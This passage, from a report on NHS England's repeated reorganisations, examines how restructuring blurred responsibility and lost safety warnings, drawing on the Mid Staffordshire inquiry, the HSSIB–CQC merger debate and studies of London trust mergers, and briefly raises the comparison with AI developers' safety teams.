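# Serial restructuring and change fatigue as a safety hazard: the NHS record and what it suggests about AI developers

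## The repeated reorganisation of the NHS

The National Health Service (NHS) is the United Kingdom's public health service. Taxes pay for most of it, and most care is free when patients receive it. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run separate services. England's is by far the largest and covers about 57 million people. A reorganisation, or restructuring, changes which bodies or teams exist, what each is responsible for, or who reports to whom. Since 1974 governments have carried out at least seven major reorganisations of the English service, and another is under way. Critics call this "redisorganisation", meaning repeated reorganisation that disrupts a service without evidence of improving it. Change fatigue is the exhaustion and withdrawal of staff who feel their superiors have forced too much change on them too often.

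Repeated reorganisation matters for safety because patients depend on bodies outside the hospital to notice when its care becomes dangerous, and governments keep abolishing, merging and renaming those bodies. Several inquiries into patient deaths, including the one into failures at Mid Staffordshire's hospitals, found that reorganisation had weakened the organisations that should have raised the alarm. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also reorganise often. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has more than once dissolved or moved safety teams, which raises the question of how far the English experience applies to AI developers.

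### Who runs and checks the English NHS

General practitioners (GPs), the family doctors whom most patients see first, mostly run their own practices under contract to the NHS. Hospitals belong mainly to NHS trusts, which are public bodies. Some, called foundation trusts, have had more freedom over their spending and their boards. A commissioner plans and pays for the care of a local population, so a trust does not decide alone what care to offer. The government also expects the commissioner to monitor the quality of the care it buys. Commissioning has passed from health authorities to primary care trusts, then to clinical commissioning groups and, since 2022, to integrated care boards (ICBs).

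NHS England oversees both trusts and commissioners. It is an "arm's-length" body, publicly funded but legally separate from ministers. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, reports in *What's in the new Health Bill?* (2026) that NHS England has allocated the service's money, produced most policy and guidance, overseen data and computer systems, and run medical training. The health secretary, who heads the ministry, the Department of Health and Social Care, answers to Parliament for the whole service.

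Two other bodies examine safety from outside this chain of command. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) has inspected health and social care since 2009 and can penalise providers that fall short. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates safety risks across the system. It follows the model of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch by keeping its evidence confidential and issuing recommendations rather than assigning blame or punishing anyone.

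Suppose babies begin to die avoidably in a maternity unit. The trust's managers should notice first. The integrated care board, which pays for the unit, should see the pattern in its figures. NHS England supervises both the trust and the board, the Care Quality Commission can inspect, and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body may investigate. Each has part of the information and needs to know what the others are doing. A reorganisation can change several of these bodies at once.

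### The reorganisations since 1974

| Date | Bodies or arrangements ended | Replacement | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Regional hospital boards, hospital management committees and local councils' health services | Regional and area health authorities | Bring hospital and community care under one management |
| 1982 | Area health authorities | District health authorities | Remove a tier and decide more locally |
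| 1991 | Health authorities' direct running of hospitals | Self-governing NHS trusts, selling care to health authorities and some GPs | Raise efficiency through competition |
| 2002 | NHS regional offices and the existing health authorities | Strategic health authorities (SHAs), which supervised each region, and primary care trusts across England | Shift power to the front line |
| 2006 | Most SHAs and about half of primary care trusts, by merger | 10 SHAs and about 150 larger primary care trusts | Strengthen commissioning and cut management costs |
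| 2013 | SHAs and primary care trusts | NHS England and 211 clinical commissioning groups; public health moved to local councils | End political interference and put GPs in charge of commissioning |
| 2022 | Clinical commissioning groups | 42 ICBs | Join up NHS care with other local services |
| 2027 (planned) | NHS England | Department of Health and Social Care | Remove duplication and restore ministers' accountability |

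Commissioning bodies have been reorganised most often. According to the King's Fund, another health think tank, there were just over 300 primary care trusts twenty years ago and there are fewer than 30 integrated care boards now, because the government is merging the 42 that began work in 2022. Primary care trusts lasted eleven years, with a round of mergers in the middle, and clinical commissioning groups lasted nine.

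Smaller changes came between the major reorganisations. According to a Nuffield Trust timeline (2022), the CQC replaced an earlier inspectorate in 2009, primary care trusts grouped themselves into 52 clusters in 2011, two years before they were abolished, and clinical commissioning groups were already merging between 2016 and 2021. Lord Darzi, a surgeon and former health minister who investigated the state of the NHS for the government in 2024, wrote of "constant flux" since the 2013 changes. The Guardian quoted his list of five national organisations that had come and gone within a decade, with their staff and functions ending up inside NHS England, which the government now plans to abolish.

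### Where the word "redisorganisation" comes from

The word "redisorganisation" became widely used through an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* in December 2001. In *The "redisorganisation" of the NHS*, Smith, Walshe and Hunter (2001), three health management academics, attacked the plan that became the 2002 reorganisation, partly because of its speed. The government had published its proposals in July, allowed six weeks for comment, and pressed on towards an April deadline without publishing the responses. The academics thought few people outside NHS management knew what the changes were.

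The editorial's main criticism was that the reorganisation was "an evidence free zone". It argued that ministers professed to base policy on research, yet cited no study suggesting that the reorganisation would improve performance, when plenty of research indicated that it might do the reverse. The editorial also cited two recent surveys. Over 80% of GPs believed that the government could not achieve its plans for the NHS in the time proposed, and more than three quarters of managers expected the reorganisation to delay the NHS Plan, the government's programme of improvements. These were forecasts from people whose relations with ministers had soured. They are good evidence that the change was unpopular with those who had to carry it out, but much weaker evidence that it harmed the service.

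The managers were less hostile than those figures suggest. Smith and colleagues wrote that most still supported the government's goals but objected to incessant instructions from the centre and to restructuring that used up the time they needed to learn new ways of organising care. The editorial described "reform fatigue" among them, an early name for change fatigue. It also noted that only the hospital trusts would come through relatively unscathed, so the upheaval would fall mainly on the bodies that planned, paid for and supervised care. Smith and colleagues themselves favoured a larger reorganisation than the one they were attacking, in which the NHS would be handed to regional governments on the Spanish or Swedish model.

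A few months later, Turner (2002), a hospital psychiatrist, wrote a letter with the same title as the editorial, *The “redisorganisation” of the NHS*. He counted six reorganisations in his 15 years as a consultant. He estimated that organisations need at least two years to work out who does what, and said that the new arrangements are typically ones that failed five years earlier. This is one doctor's experience, but if his estimate is roughly right, the service spent about half of the four years between the 2002 and 2006 reorganisations working out who did what.

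The second paper that made the word familiar, *A surrealistic mega-analysis of redisorganization theories* (Oxman, Sackett and colleagues, 2005), is a spoof of a systematic review, the kind of study that pools all the research on a medical question. Oxman and colleagues admit in the methods section that they made most of it up, and their data collection consisted of "a large trash bin on wheels". The figures, including the estimate that a change of regime leads to reorganisation 99% of the time, are part of the joke and should not be cited as findings. The glossary defines "accordianization" as continuous cycles of centralising and decentralising that keep everyone confused, with the NHS as the best example.

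Two of the satire's writers, David Sackett and Iain Chalmers, were leaders of the movement to make doctors test treatments before using them widely. Their argument was that a minister can restructure a whole health service without the ethics committee approval that a researcher needs to try a new drug on patients. Oxman and colleagues called the result "uncontrolled, unplanned experimentation" on staff and patients. They proposed ethics committees for reorganisations, to be run for a fee by their own fictitious consultancy. The satire does not address one limit of the comparison, which is that a government can seldom reorganise half a national service and compare it with the other half, as researchers can with patients in a drug trial.

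The coalition government that took office in May 2010 had promised to stop top-down reorganisations of the NHS. Two months later, its health secretary, Andrew Lansley, announced the changes that took effect in 2013. Walshe, who had co-written the 2001 editorial, criticised the plan in the same journal. *Reorganisation of the NHS in England* (Walshe, 2010) objected that ministers had written it "at breakneck speed in about six weeks" and that it was short on detail. Little of the existing structure would survive. Lansley's plan was for about 500 groups of GPs to commission care, but the service ended up with 211.

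### The case for reorganising, and the case against

Other governments besides the coalition have reorganised the NHS after criticising or ruling out reorganisation. Labour said on taking office in 1997 that the NHS had suffered too much structural reform, but by 2001 it was launching what Smith and colleagues called the largest reorganisation for two decades. In early 2025 the health secretary, Wes Streeting, repeated that he would not abolish NHS England, saying that changing job titles and email addresses would do nothing for patients. Hoddinott's *One year on* recounts that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced its abolition a few weeks later. The politicians' reasons for changing course deserve consideration.

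The best of those reasons is that a bad structure does damage for as long as it lasts. NHS England was meant to fix a structural fault. Dayan and Merry (2025), in *The reasons for NHS England's rise and fall are not going away*, point out that politicians had real grounds for giving up some control over the service, because the old arrangement was not working. The 2012 Act that created NHS England aimed to end "political interference in the NHS". By 2018, according to the King's Fund's *NHS reforms have failed to take the politics out of the NHS*, the health secretary was as closely involved in running the service as his predecessors had been. This left the service with two headquarters, NHS England and the health department.

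The present government says it is correcting that fault. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet on the legislation, reports complaints from local leaders about "2 centres" whose overlapping roles produce conflicting instructions. The department argues that these can overwhelm managers and that they leave voters unsure whom to hold responsible. Darzi's investigation had also found accountability unclear. The health minister Karin Smyth gave MPs much the same reasons in a June 2026 committee debate, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 1* (2026), and added that the centre had grown significantly in size and cost since 2013.

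The case for the reorganisation is also financial. The government intends to halve the combined staff of NHS England and the department. The department's top civil servant told MPs that redundancies across the wider reorganisation would cost about £1 billion to £1.3 billion, and that removing 18,000 posts would save more than £1 billion a year by 2029 (Dunton, 2025, *DHSC says health-reorganisation redundancy bill could hit £1.3bn*). On those figures, little more than a year of full savings would cover the redundancy costs. The figures leave out the cost of disruption, which is what critics worry about.

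Independent observers largely accept the account of the problem. The Nuffield Trust agrees that there was unhelpful duplication. Even Lansley, whose reform created NHS England, writes in *Abolishing NHS England won’t solve anything* that it had grown into "a department outside of the department", far beyond the original plan. But the trust disagrees with the solution. It judges that most NHS restructures fail to achieve their goals because officials are busy reorganising themselves instead of improving services. It bases this on its study of past reorganisations, though nobody can know how the same years would have gone under the old structures. The trust also objects to the staff cuts because nearly half of the people in the two organisations do operational jobs, such as running computer systems, and do not duplicate anyone's work on policy. Removing half the posts must therefore cut many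 jobs that are not duplicated.

*Abolished to perfection?* (Dayan, Reed and colleagues, 2025), published jointly by the Nuffield Trust and the Institute for Government, a think tank, examines how to abolish NHS England well. It draws on earlier reorganisations and on two private discussions with officials and outside experts. The Institute lists simpler accountability, clearer priorities and savings among the possible gains, and less coherent policy, a stronger culture of blame, and the loss of skills and capacity among the risks.

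Reformers argue that having two headquarters keeps responsibility unclear, while critics argue that the changeover itself blurs it. Both can be right. A single well-chosen reorganisation might then do more good than harm if the new structure lasts long enough, but the English record gives little reason to expect that it will. Edwards (2018), in *Avoiding groundhog day*, suggests that one reason structures do not last is that the NHS is so large that any design will suit some places or kinds of care badly, which tempts the next government to replace it. He allows that replacement is sometimes justified, but takes the number of attempts as a sign that there is no perfect solution.

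### The Health Bill in December 2026

Abolishing NHS England requires an Act of Parliament, and none had been passed as of the latest available record. The Health Bill finished its report stage in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 and went to the House of Lords, which debated its principles on 13 October. UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026), updated on 26 November, lists the bill as still in committee in the Lords, where members examine it line by line, with a seventh list of amendments published two days earlier. The government aims to complete the abolition in April 2027.

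The reorganisation has moved well ahead of the legislation. Hoddinott reports in *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?* that the government had already made staff redundant and merged teams by September. By then Burnham and Cooper had replaced Starmer and Streeting, and had inherited a dispute between the department's leaders, who wanted to absorb everything, and NHS England's, who wanted to keep the running of the service at some distance from politicians. Hoddinott had called the reorganisation ill-judged six months earlier, but argued that stopping it now would be wrong. Reversing it after staff have left and teams have merged would require another reorganisation.

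The May 2026 version of the plans would have moved HSSIB's work into the CQC, putting safety investigators who do not assign blame inside a regulator that can punish. The Nuffield Trust saw no clear point in this, since HSSIB would lose some independence while its duties stayed much the same, and the government itself had repeatedly described the CQC as struggling. In October the Department of Health and Social Care revised its fact sheet to reflect new proposals that preserve HSSIB's current legal status. By then, the investigators had spent months expecting HSSIB to stop being a separate body.

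The critics' complaints, from the 2001 editorial to the briefings of 2026, point to three ways reorganisation could make care less safe. First, it can blur responsibility and destroy organisational memory, the knowledge held in an organisation's records and by its staff, including which risks are still open. Second, it can stall safety work while the people responsible for it redesign their own organisations or apply for their own jobs. Third, it can wear staff down until they lack the energy to notice problems or the will to report them.

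## How reorganisation blurs responsibility and loses knowledge of risks

Reorganisation tends to blur responsibility and lose knowledge at the same time. When ministers abolish a body or merge it with its neighbours, officials divide its duties among the successors, and some duties end up with two bodies or with none. Meanwhile, the people who knew which hospitals were in trouble take redundancy or find other jobs. Unless they wrote down their unresolved concerns and the newcomers read them, staff at the new body may think a hospital is safe only because nobody has told them otherwise.

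England's best-documented case is Stafford Hospital, where between 2005 and 2008 many patients suffered what the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) called "appalling care". Its chairman, the barrister Robert Francis, had already examined patients' care inside the hospital, and this second inquiry asked why no outside body had stepped in. Francis questioned the officials who ran those bodies and read their papers, so his report gives unusual detail on what passed from one body to the next. However, most witnesses were recalling events from about five years earlier, and several had reputations to defend.

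### Who was supposed to be watching

A local commissioner bought the hospital's services, a strategic health authority supervised the region, and a national regulator carried out inspections. The government replaced all three between 2002 and 2009. The table uses the inquiry's chronology.

| Year | Lead commissioner | Strategic health authority | Regulator | Warning or event at Stafford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
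| 2002 | South West Staffordshire primary care trust (new) | Shropshire and Staffordshire (new) | Commission for Health Improvement | Inspectors report low staffing, especially of nurses, and poor clinical data |
| 2003 | Same | Same | Same | Reviewers find serious gaps in emergency care for children |
| 2004 | Same | Same | Healthcare Commission replaces the Commission for Health Improvement | The trust's official performance rating falls to zero stars |
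| 2005 | Same | Same, with an interim chief executive from August | Healthcare Commission | Reviewers raise concerns about cancer services; the trust plans staff cuts |
| 2006 | South Staffordshire primary care trust from October (merger of four) | West Midlands from July (merger of three) | Healthcare Commission | A second children's review finds "immediate risks" |
| 2007 | South Staffordshire | West Midlands | Healthcare Commission | Published death rates put the trust second worst in the country |
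| 2008 | Same | Same | Healthcare Commission, joined in February by Monitor | The Healthcare Commission opens an investigation in March |
| 2009 | Same | Same | CQC replaces the Healthcare Commission; Monitor stays | The Healthcare Commission publishes its findings in March |

Foundation trusts had a separate regulator, Monitor. The Healthcare Commission could investigate a foundation trust, but it had to persuade Monitor to act on the results. Ian Kennedy, who chaired the Commission, had earlier led an inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol and recommended that one organisation oversee all regulation of hospitals. He told Francis that he heard of the plan for Monitor only at a late stage, and that the officials designing the two regulators seemed not to have talked to each other.

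This division between the Healthcare Commission and Monitor mattered at Stafford. In January 2008 the Commission told the strategic health authority that it was considering an investigation. It informed Monitor of its interest on 5 February, four days after Monitor had made the hospital's trust a foundation trust. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry judged the trust "completely unfit" for that status. Its chair, Robert Francis, could not say how far poor relations between the two regulators had contributed to the mistake.

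Responsibility was no clearer among the commissioners. The law required primary care trusts to monitor the quality of the care they bought. William Price, chief executive of the South West Staffordshire trust until 2006, told the inquiry that he had no routine system for doing so at Stafford, and that the strategic health authority had made clear that money came first. Jean-Pierre Parsons ran the neighbouring Cannock Chase trust, which bought about 40% of the hospital's services. His quality committee checked the services that Cannock Chase provided itself, such as podiatry, but not the hospital's. Looking back, he thought there had been "too many players", each assuming that someone else would deal with quality.

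The government intended the 2006 reorganisation to give primary care trusts most of the responsibility for supervising hospitals, but the strategic health authorities stepped back before the new trusts were ready to take over. According to the inquiry, this made it easier for poor care to go unnoticed. The West Midlands authority had to cut its predecessors' staff by 60%, to 75 people, and was responsible for 57 NHS organisations. Its chief executive, Cynthia Bower, said that nobody expected it to check the quality of care where no problem was apparent. The primary care trusts often knew less about the services they were buying than the hospitals did.

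Many bodies were partly responsible, and Francis declined to single out individuals. He thought naming them a "futile exercise" when so many were accountable (Kmietowicz, 2013, *Organisations not individual people are to blame, says Francis*). In its summary of his findings, the Health Foundation, a health research charity, describes the agencies' responsibilities as poorly defined and says constant reorganisation made this worse. The poorly defined responsibilities do seem to have come first, since Price and Parsons were already unsure of their duties, or neglecting them, before their trusts merged.

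### One warning, from 2003 to 2008

One warning shows how a known risk can remain unresolved through a reorganisation. In May 2003 a visiting team reviewing Stafford's care of critically ill children found that the accident and emergency department (A&E) had no triage for children who arrived by their own transport, so no nurse checked which of them needed help first. Within days Jane Eminson, who ran the reviews, wrote to the trust calling this an immediate risk. The full report went to the trust, the strategic health authority and Price. The trust sent back an action plan, but Francis found no sign that the review group checked whether the trust had carried it out.

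The strategic health authority raised the matter in 2004. According to its notes, the trust's director of nursing replied that some of the issues had "no resonance with her". She later told the inquiry that she had meant a different review, but Francis was not persuaded.

Reviewers returned in January 2006 and found that the hospital met about half of the relevant standards. For much of the day, nobody in A&E had training in life support for children. Patients could wait up to two hours having seen only a receptionist. Eminson wrote to the trust again, with a copy to the strategic health authority. She wrote that responsibility for making sure the trust acted was "being clarified". The trust answered with a plan to include the training in its programme for the following year, and Eminson accepted it. Paulette Myers, who led the authority's work on standards of care, was on leave. She told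 the inquiry that she would have sent the plan back because it named nobody to do the work and set no end dates.

The final report came out in June 2006. As Eminson understood it, responsibility for following up with the trust then passed to the primary care trusts, which would cease to exist four months later. Her covering letter lists Price and Parsons as recipients, but neither could remember the report, and the inquiry found no trace of it in their organisations' papers. Price wondered whether it had arrived in "that strange period" when shadow arrangements for the merged trust were already starting. Stuart Poynor, who became chief executive of the merged trust, did not think he had ever seen it.

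The new strategic health authority had a chance to notice what the primary care trusts had missed. Eminson briefed Eamonn Kelly, its acting director of commissioning, in August, about six weeks after he started work. In December she wrote to him naming Stafford as one of the hospitals that had made too little progress since the first review. Kelly did not think he had read the report. He agreed to pass her letter to a colleague who handled performance, but later could not find any emails showing what happened next. Eminson did not ask what had become of it, because she had left their discussion believing that this was no longer her group's job. A third review raised concerns about the same service in 2008.

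Every stage of the mechanism appears in this episode, including a duty that could have belonged to either of two parties and a report that reached neither successor's chief executive. But the children's service had been unsafe since at least 2003. The same primary care trust and strategic health authority had been in place for three years before the mergers, and both had received the first report. Reorganisation may explain why the second chance to protect the hospital's young patients was missed, but it cannot explain why the first was. Francis also criticised the new authority, writing that if its staff had put children's safety first, it was difficult to see how they could have ignored the 2006 report.

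### What the new bodies inherited

The merged primary care trust received very little in writing. Price left a 12-page "End of Term Report" and Parsons left a note of just over two pages. According to the inquiry, neither covered the safety or quality of the hospital's care. Geraint Griffiths, who arrived in November 2006 to manage the contract with the hospital, found that the old chief executives and most of their directors had gone. The remaining staff were mostly from the level below and did not necessarily know what he needed to know. He had almost no documents apart from board papers and financial data.

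One doctor from the old organisation suspected that its managers had deliberately kept quiet to give the new trust a fresh start with local hospitals. Francis found no evidence for this and thought it more likely that the managers passed on nothing about safety because they did not regard it as central to their job. He added that some of the earlier warnings would have been in the old trusts' files, where the new trust could have found them.

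Poynor also described a loss of relationships, which better records could not have prevented. Commissioners hear about trouble at a hospital partly through informal contacts, and people confide only in those they trust. He said repeated reorganisations never leave enough time to rebuild those relationships. Alex Fox, who chaired the merged trust, agreed that personal relationships built up over years had gone.

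The handover between strategic health authorities was no better. Bower told the inquiry that she knew of no formal handover meetings between the three old authorities and hers. She had assumed that people would mention any hospital that worried them, and in some cases they did. Rashmi Shukla, the new medical director, received two short documents, one of them apparently an unfinished draft. The fuller one contained almost nothing about individual hospitals, but in it Myers warned that the old authority was "struggling to keep up" with reports of serious incidents because everyone else in her team had left. Myers was certain there were other documents, but Shukla seems never to have received them.

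This way of working depends on somebody having already recognised a problem. If nobody in the old organisation was worried about a hospital, nobody mentioned it, and the new staff took the silence as reassurance. For the same reason, a thorough handover might not have helped at Stafford, where several organisations had never put the warnings together. Francis thought that even the best system would probably have passed on no clear concerns from the old strategic health authority, because none seemed to have registered there.

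### How much Francis blamed on reorganisation

Francis put the main blame on the trust's own board. In his letter to the health secretary, he wrote that it had failed to listen to patients and staff and had tolerated poor standards. It had also pursued waiting-time targets, a balanced budget and foundation status at the expense of acceptable care. Inspectors had found too few nurses in 2001, when their own organisation was the only body in the table that existed, and by 2005 the trust was planning further staff cuts. None of this came from merging commissioners, though the pursuit of foundation status is harder to classify because structural reform had created that status.

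Francis listed eight causes for the failure of the outside bodies, without claiming that the list was complete. Most concern culture and standards, such as giving more weight to good news than to bad. Two, poor communication between agencies and the assumption that someone else would act, describe blurred responsibility. The last is a failure to appreciate the risk that repeated reorganisation would destroy an organisation's "corporate memory" and distract people from their work. He criticised the government for carrying out the 2006 changes apparently without assessing the danger to patients. However, he concluded that culture, rather than gaps in the system or a shortage of resources, had stopped officials at the West Midlands authority from seeing how serious matters were.

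Some of the inquiry's evidence favours the mergers. David Colin-Thomé, a doctor who reviewed the commissioners' part in the affair at the health secretary's request in 2009, named poor handover as a key factor in the failure to act, but he also thought the mergers had eventually pooled expertise and strengthened supervision in the area. David Nicholson, who led all three strategic health authorities while preparing their merger, had found the Shropshire and Staffordshire authority less willing to intervene than Birmingham's. Keeping the old structure would have preserved that reluctance as well as the staff's knowledge.

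Local GPs offer a rough comparison, in which continuity did not protect patients when nobody was collecting information about problems. The GPs went on seeing the same patients while the bodies above them changed, but they raised no substantial concerns with the commissioners until the Healthcare Commission announced its investigation. Francis found that they dealt with problems one patient at a time and had no system for spotting a pattern.

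We cannot determine from the hospital's death rates how much harm reorganisation did. The figures published in April 2007 were standardised mortality ratios, which compare deaths with the number expected from patients' ages and diagnoses. If clerks record diagnoses wrongly, the expected number is wrong too, and auditors had found errors in a fifth of the trust's records that January. The trust and the strategic health authority therefore had some reason to question the ratio. Francis accepted that there was more than one view of such statistics, but he faulted the authority for attacking the method without also reviewing patients' notes and speaking to bereaved families.

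The often-repeated claim that hundreds of patients died needlessly at Stafford comes from ratios of this kind, which cannot show which deaths better care would have prevented. The timing also does not suggest that the mergers caused the high mortality. Andrew Lansley told Parliament in 2010 that the trust's mortality had been significantly above average since 2003, three years before the mergers.

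Bill Kirkup's 2015 investigation into maternity care at Furness General Hospital, part of the Morecambe Bay trust in north-west England, found a similar sequence of causes. Kirkup concluded that different care could have been expected to save 11 babies and one mother. He found that the failures began in the unit, where clinical skills were poor and midwives and doctors worked badly together, and that outside bodies then missed repeated chances to intervene. The division of responsibility between the CQC, then new, and the rest of the NHS was unclear, he found, and he worried that the scale of the 2013 reorganisation would draw attention away from quality. Both inquiries treat reorganisation as one reason a hospital's failures went unnoticed for longer.

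### The end of the National Patient Safety Agency

In 2012, during that reorganisation, the government abolished the National Patient Safety Agency, which ran the national system for NHS staff to report mistakes and near misses and sent hospitals alerts about dangers. The BBC's *Few may mourn NHS England's demise, but what comes next is uncertain* describes the agency as imperfect but admired around the world for its sole focus on safety. NHS England absorbed its work. The national safety team moved again in 2016, to NHS Improvement, a separate body, and returned when NHS England absorbed that body too. The work will move again when NHS England is abolished.

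Incident reporting therefore continued, but inside an organisation that also had to manage budgets, waiting lists and its own reputation. It is hard to establish whether this harmed patients. A scandal at East Kent's hospitals shows that keeping knowledge in one place is not enough. An independent review found that at least 45 babies who died between 2009 and 2020 might have survived with better care. NHS England had known of concerns about the maternity service since 2013, yet the review found that its safety structures did not identify the trust as a problem. Helen Gittos, whose daughter died there in 2014, told the BBC that she was glad the government was scrapping NHS England. Scrapping it puts its organisational memory at risk, but for families like hers, NHS England did too little with what it knew.

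### The present reorganisation

The abolition of NHS England has revived the same worries among people who remember earlier reorganisations. Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner, who speaks for patients on the safety of medicines and medical devices, worked in a primary care trust during the 2013 reorganisation. Less than two weeks after the abolition was announced, she told MPs on the Health and Social Care Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that such changes always risk losing organisational memory and distracting staff. Her small office had several pieces of work open with NHS England, including on valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm babies in the womb, and surgical mesh, an implant that has injured many women. She planned to find out which policy team would take over each one, so that nobody dropped it in the transition.

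Sharon Brennan of National Voices, a coalition of health charities, told the same committee that member charities already found it hard to tell who was responsible for patients' experience within an integrated care board. She feared that deep cuts to the boards would make this worse. One charity had told her that everyone at its local board was facing possible redundancy and that people had stopped answering emails. Hughes and Brennan were describing what might go wrong, and neither reported that it had yet harmed a patient.

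By the following spring, it was apparently no longer clear who was responsible for arranging health services, such as speech therapy, for children with special educational needs and disabilities. Integrated care boards arrange these services, but Stuart Hoddinott of the Institute for Government told MPs that his team had heard of boards cutting the entire function because a national blueprint of May 2025 indicated that the work might move elsewhere. The Department of Health and Social Care, meanwhile, told the Institute that it expected boards to continue the work and that NHS England had to make sure they did. The Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records both his account and a likely source of the confusion. Sarah Walter of the NHS Alliance, which represents NHS organisations, said that a revised list in December 2025 had left with the boards some functions that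 the blueprint had marked for transfer.

Hoddinott did not name the boards or say how many there were, and he was repeating what others had told his team. Still, his account closely fits the pattern at Stafford. Three sets of officials each had a different idea of who was responsible, and the people nearest the service acted on theirs first.

### Whether to put safety investigators inside the regulator

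The plan to move HSSIB into the CQC, as it stood in May 2026, came from a 2025 review of the patient safety landscape by Penny Dash, a doctor who chairs NHS England. Dash also thinks responsibility is blurred, but she blames the number of organisations. She counted about 150 or 160 bodies with some role in the quality of care. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, cited her finding that about 30 public inquiries in 30 years had produced 1,400 recommendations. Dash argues that with so many bodies, what one learns does not reach the others.

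Dash defended the merger before the Health and Social Care Committee in May 2026, arguing that CQC inspectors visit hospitals, GP practices and care homes all the time, so they could spot a recurring danger and ask the investigators to study it in depth. She also thought HSSIB had chosen some of its subjects badly. It had examined the treatment of patients in hospital corridors, a problem whose causes officials already understood, when it could have looked at why surgeons still sometimes leave swabs inside patients. Her review proposed that a board of national health leaders agree the scope of HSSIB's investigations.

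Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, replied that she knew of no evidence of confusion between the two bodies. The CQC judges how well an organisation performs, while HSSIB studies risks that can arise in good hospitals as well as bad ones. She also did not think HSSIB had added much to the total number of recommendations. It had made 37 since its launch in October 2023, all to national organisations.

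She worried more that staff would stop talking to investigators. The law protects what people tell HSSIB in confidence, with limited exceptions, and she said they often tell her investigators things they would not tell a regulator. She thought even an email from a CQC address would change the conversation. Hunt, who set up HSSIB's predecessor, gave the example of a midwife who admits to breaking the rules. The CQC might have a legal duty to use that information, and one part of the organisation could take another to the High Court to get it. Even if Parliament could rule that out, the midwife might not believe that her account was protected.

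Carl Macrae, a professor who studies safety in organisations, raised a further conflict. HSSIB examines the whole system, including the CQC, so after a merger one part of the CQC would investigate another. He cited the 2015 Shoreham air show crash, after which the police asked the High Court to release material held by air accident investigators. By his account, the court refused because disclosure would discourage people from speaking to investigators in future. Macrae found it very hard to imagine legal drafting that would make the merger safe.

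Most of these witnesses had a stake in the outcome. Dash was defending her own proposal, Hunt his own creation and Benneyworth the body she runs, and nobody offered a measurement of how many staff would stay silent. The objection is still serious, because it involves a way of losing knowledge that Stafford does not illustrate. An organisation can keep its staff and files through a merger but learn less afterwards if people no longer trust it with what they know. Dash replied that officials were working on legal protections, and that she would speak out if they could not find any.

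The witnesses disagreed less about timing. The CQC, still recovering from a failed restructuring of its own, had no permanent chair or chief executive in May 2026. Dash thought it could be ready about a year after filling those posts, whereas Hunt expected it to take several years. In the Health Bill's impact assessment, the department promised to satisfy itself that the CQC was ready before any transfer. Benneyworth had asked more than once how the department would judge this and had received no answer.

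In October 2026 the department revised its fact sheet on the bill to reflect new proposals that preserve HSSIB's current legal status.

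## How reorganisation stalls safety work

A merger can stall safety work even if everyone keeps their job and no files are lost. Inspecting wards, investigating incidents and checking that hospitals do what they promised all take the time of managers and senior clinicians, who are also the people a reorganisation keeps busiest. They have to design the new structure, write its job descriptions and apply for the posts. People put off decisions until they know who is entitled to make them. If the organisation replaces its computer systems at the same time, staff must also learn a new way of recording their work while still doing it.

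Reorganisation has already delayed decisions in the New Hospital Programme, the government's £60 billion plan to build hospitals in England. Civil Service World's *NHS England abolition 'is hampering £60bn New Hospital Programme'* describes an early 2026 update from the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Changes in responsibilities had slowed funding approvals and the signing of contracts, and a recruitment freeze had made posts harder to fill. In November 2025, 138 of the programme's 357 public-sector posts (39%) were vacant. The health department considered the vacancies a significant risk but could do little about them until it had settled its own future structure. The vacancy rate had already been 31% in 2023, before the abolition of NHS England was announced, so the reorganisation can explain only part of the shortage.

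### The London trust mergers

The best-known estimate of the time lost comes from a study of London trusts by Naomi Fulop and colleagues, published in the *British Medical Journal* in August 2002. *All Pain and No Gain?* (Protopsaltis, Fulop and colleagues, 2003) describes the study's methods. The researchers read the consultation papers for nine mergers that took effect in 1998 and 1999, and interviewed 14 people at the health authorities concerned. They then studied four of the mergers closely: one of acute hospitals, one of mental health services and two of community services. About two years after those mergers, they carried out 96 interviews, a third of them with people outside the trusts.

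Interviewees at all four trusts agreed that the merger had affected services, and several said it had set back service development by more than 18 months. Senior managers tended to stress the benefits. Service managers and outsiders were more critical, and blamed a period when nobody was concentrating on running services. At the merged acute trust, planned changes to A&E, maternity and pathology had still not happened. The study's most direct evidence about safety work is the opinion of a few members of community health councils, the patients' watchdogs of the time. They believed that certain services had neglected clinical governance, the routines by which a trust checks and improves its care.

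The delay had grown by the third year. Fulop told HSJ (2002), a magazine for health service managers, that trusts were regaining control but that some service developments were now two and a half years late. Management savings averaged £178,700 in the first year and £346,800 in the second, less than the target of about £500,000 a year that planners had promised. *The Process and Impact of Trust Mergers in the National Health Service* (Hutchings, Allen and colleagues, 2003) found that the prospect of reinvesting such savings in services had been an important reason for merging.

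The 18 months is an estimate by people who lived through the mergers, and the researchers had no unmerged trusts for comparison, so some of the delay might have happened anyway. Health authorities privately told the team that they had used certain mergers to impose new management on trusts they thought badly run. Nigel Edwards, then policy director of the NHS Confederation, said in HSJ that February that a number of merged hospitals had long been deeply dysfunctional. He still put the usual loss at 18 months to two years, citing research from business as well as the NHS. In the same article the Commission for Health Improvement, then the inspectorate, warned that merging trusts quite commonly "take their eye off the ball of clinical quality".

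The mental health trust seems to have lost the least. Protopsaltis and colleagues say this was largely because it had handed the management of services to teams in each London borough before the merger, so the people running local care could carry on while the trust above them changed. The mental health trust and both community trusts also benefited from sharing clinical practice, and the mergers brought together specialist services that had been scattered.

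### How the Care Quality Commission reorganised itself

The London mergers distracted people who provide care. In 2023 the CQC, which checks that care, went through a reorganisation that was at least as disruptive. After publishing a new strategy in 2021, it had set out to change its structure, its method of judging services and its computer system at about the same time. Two reviews in October 2024 examined the results. Penny Dash, who later became chair of NHS England, led one, and Mike Richards, the CQC's chief inspector of hospitals from 2013 to 2017, led the other.

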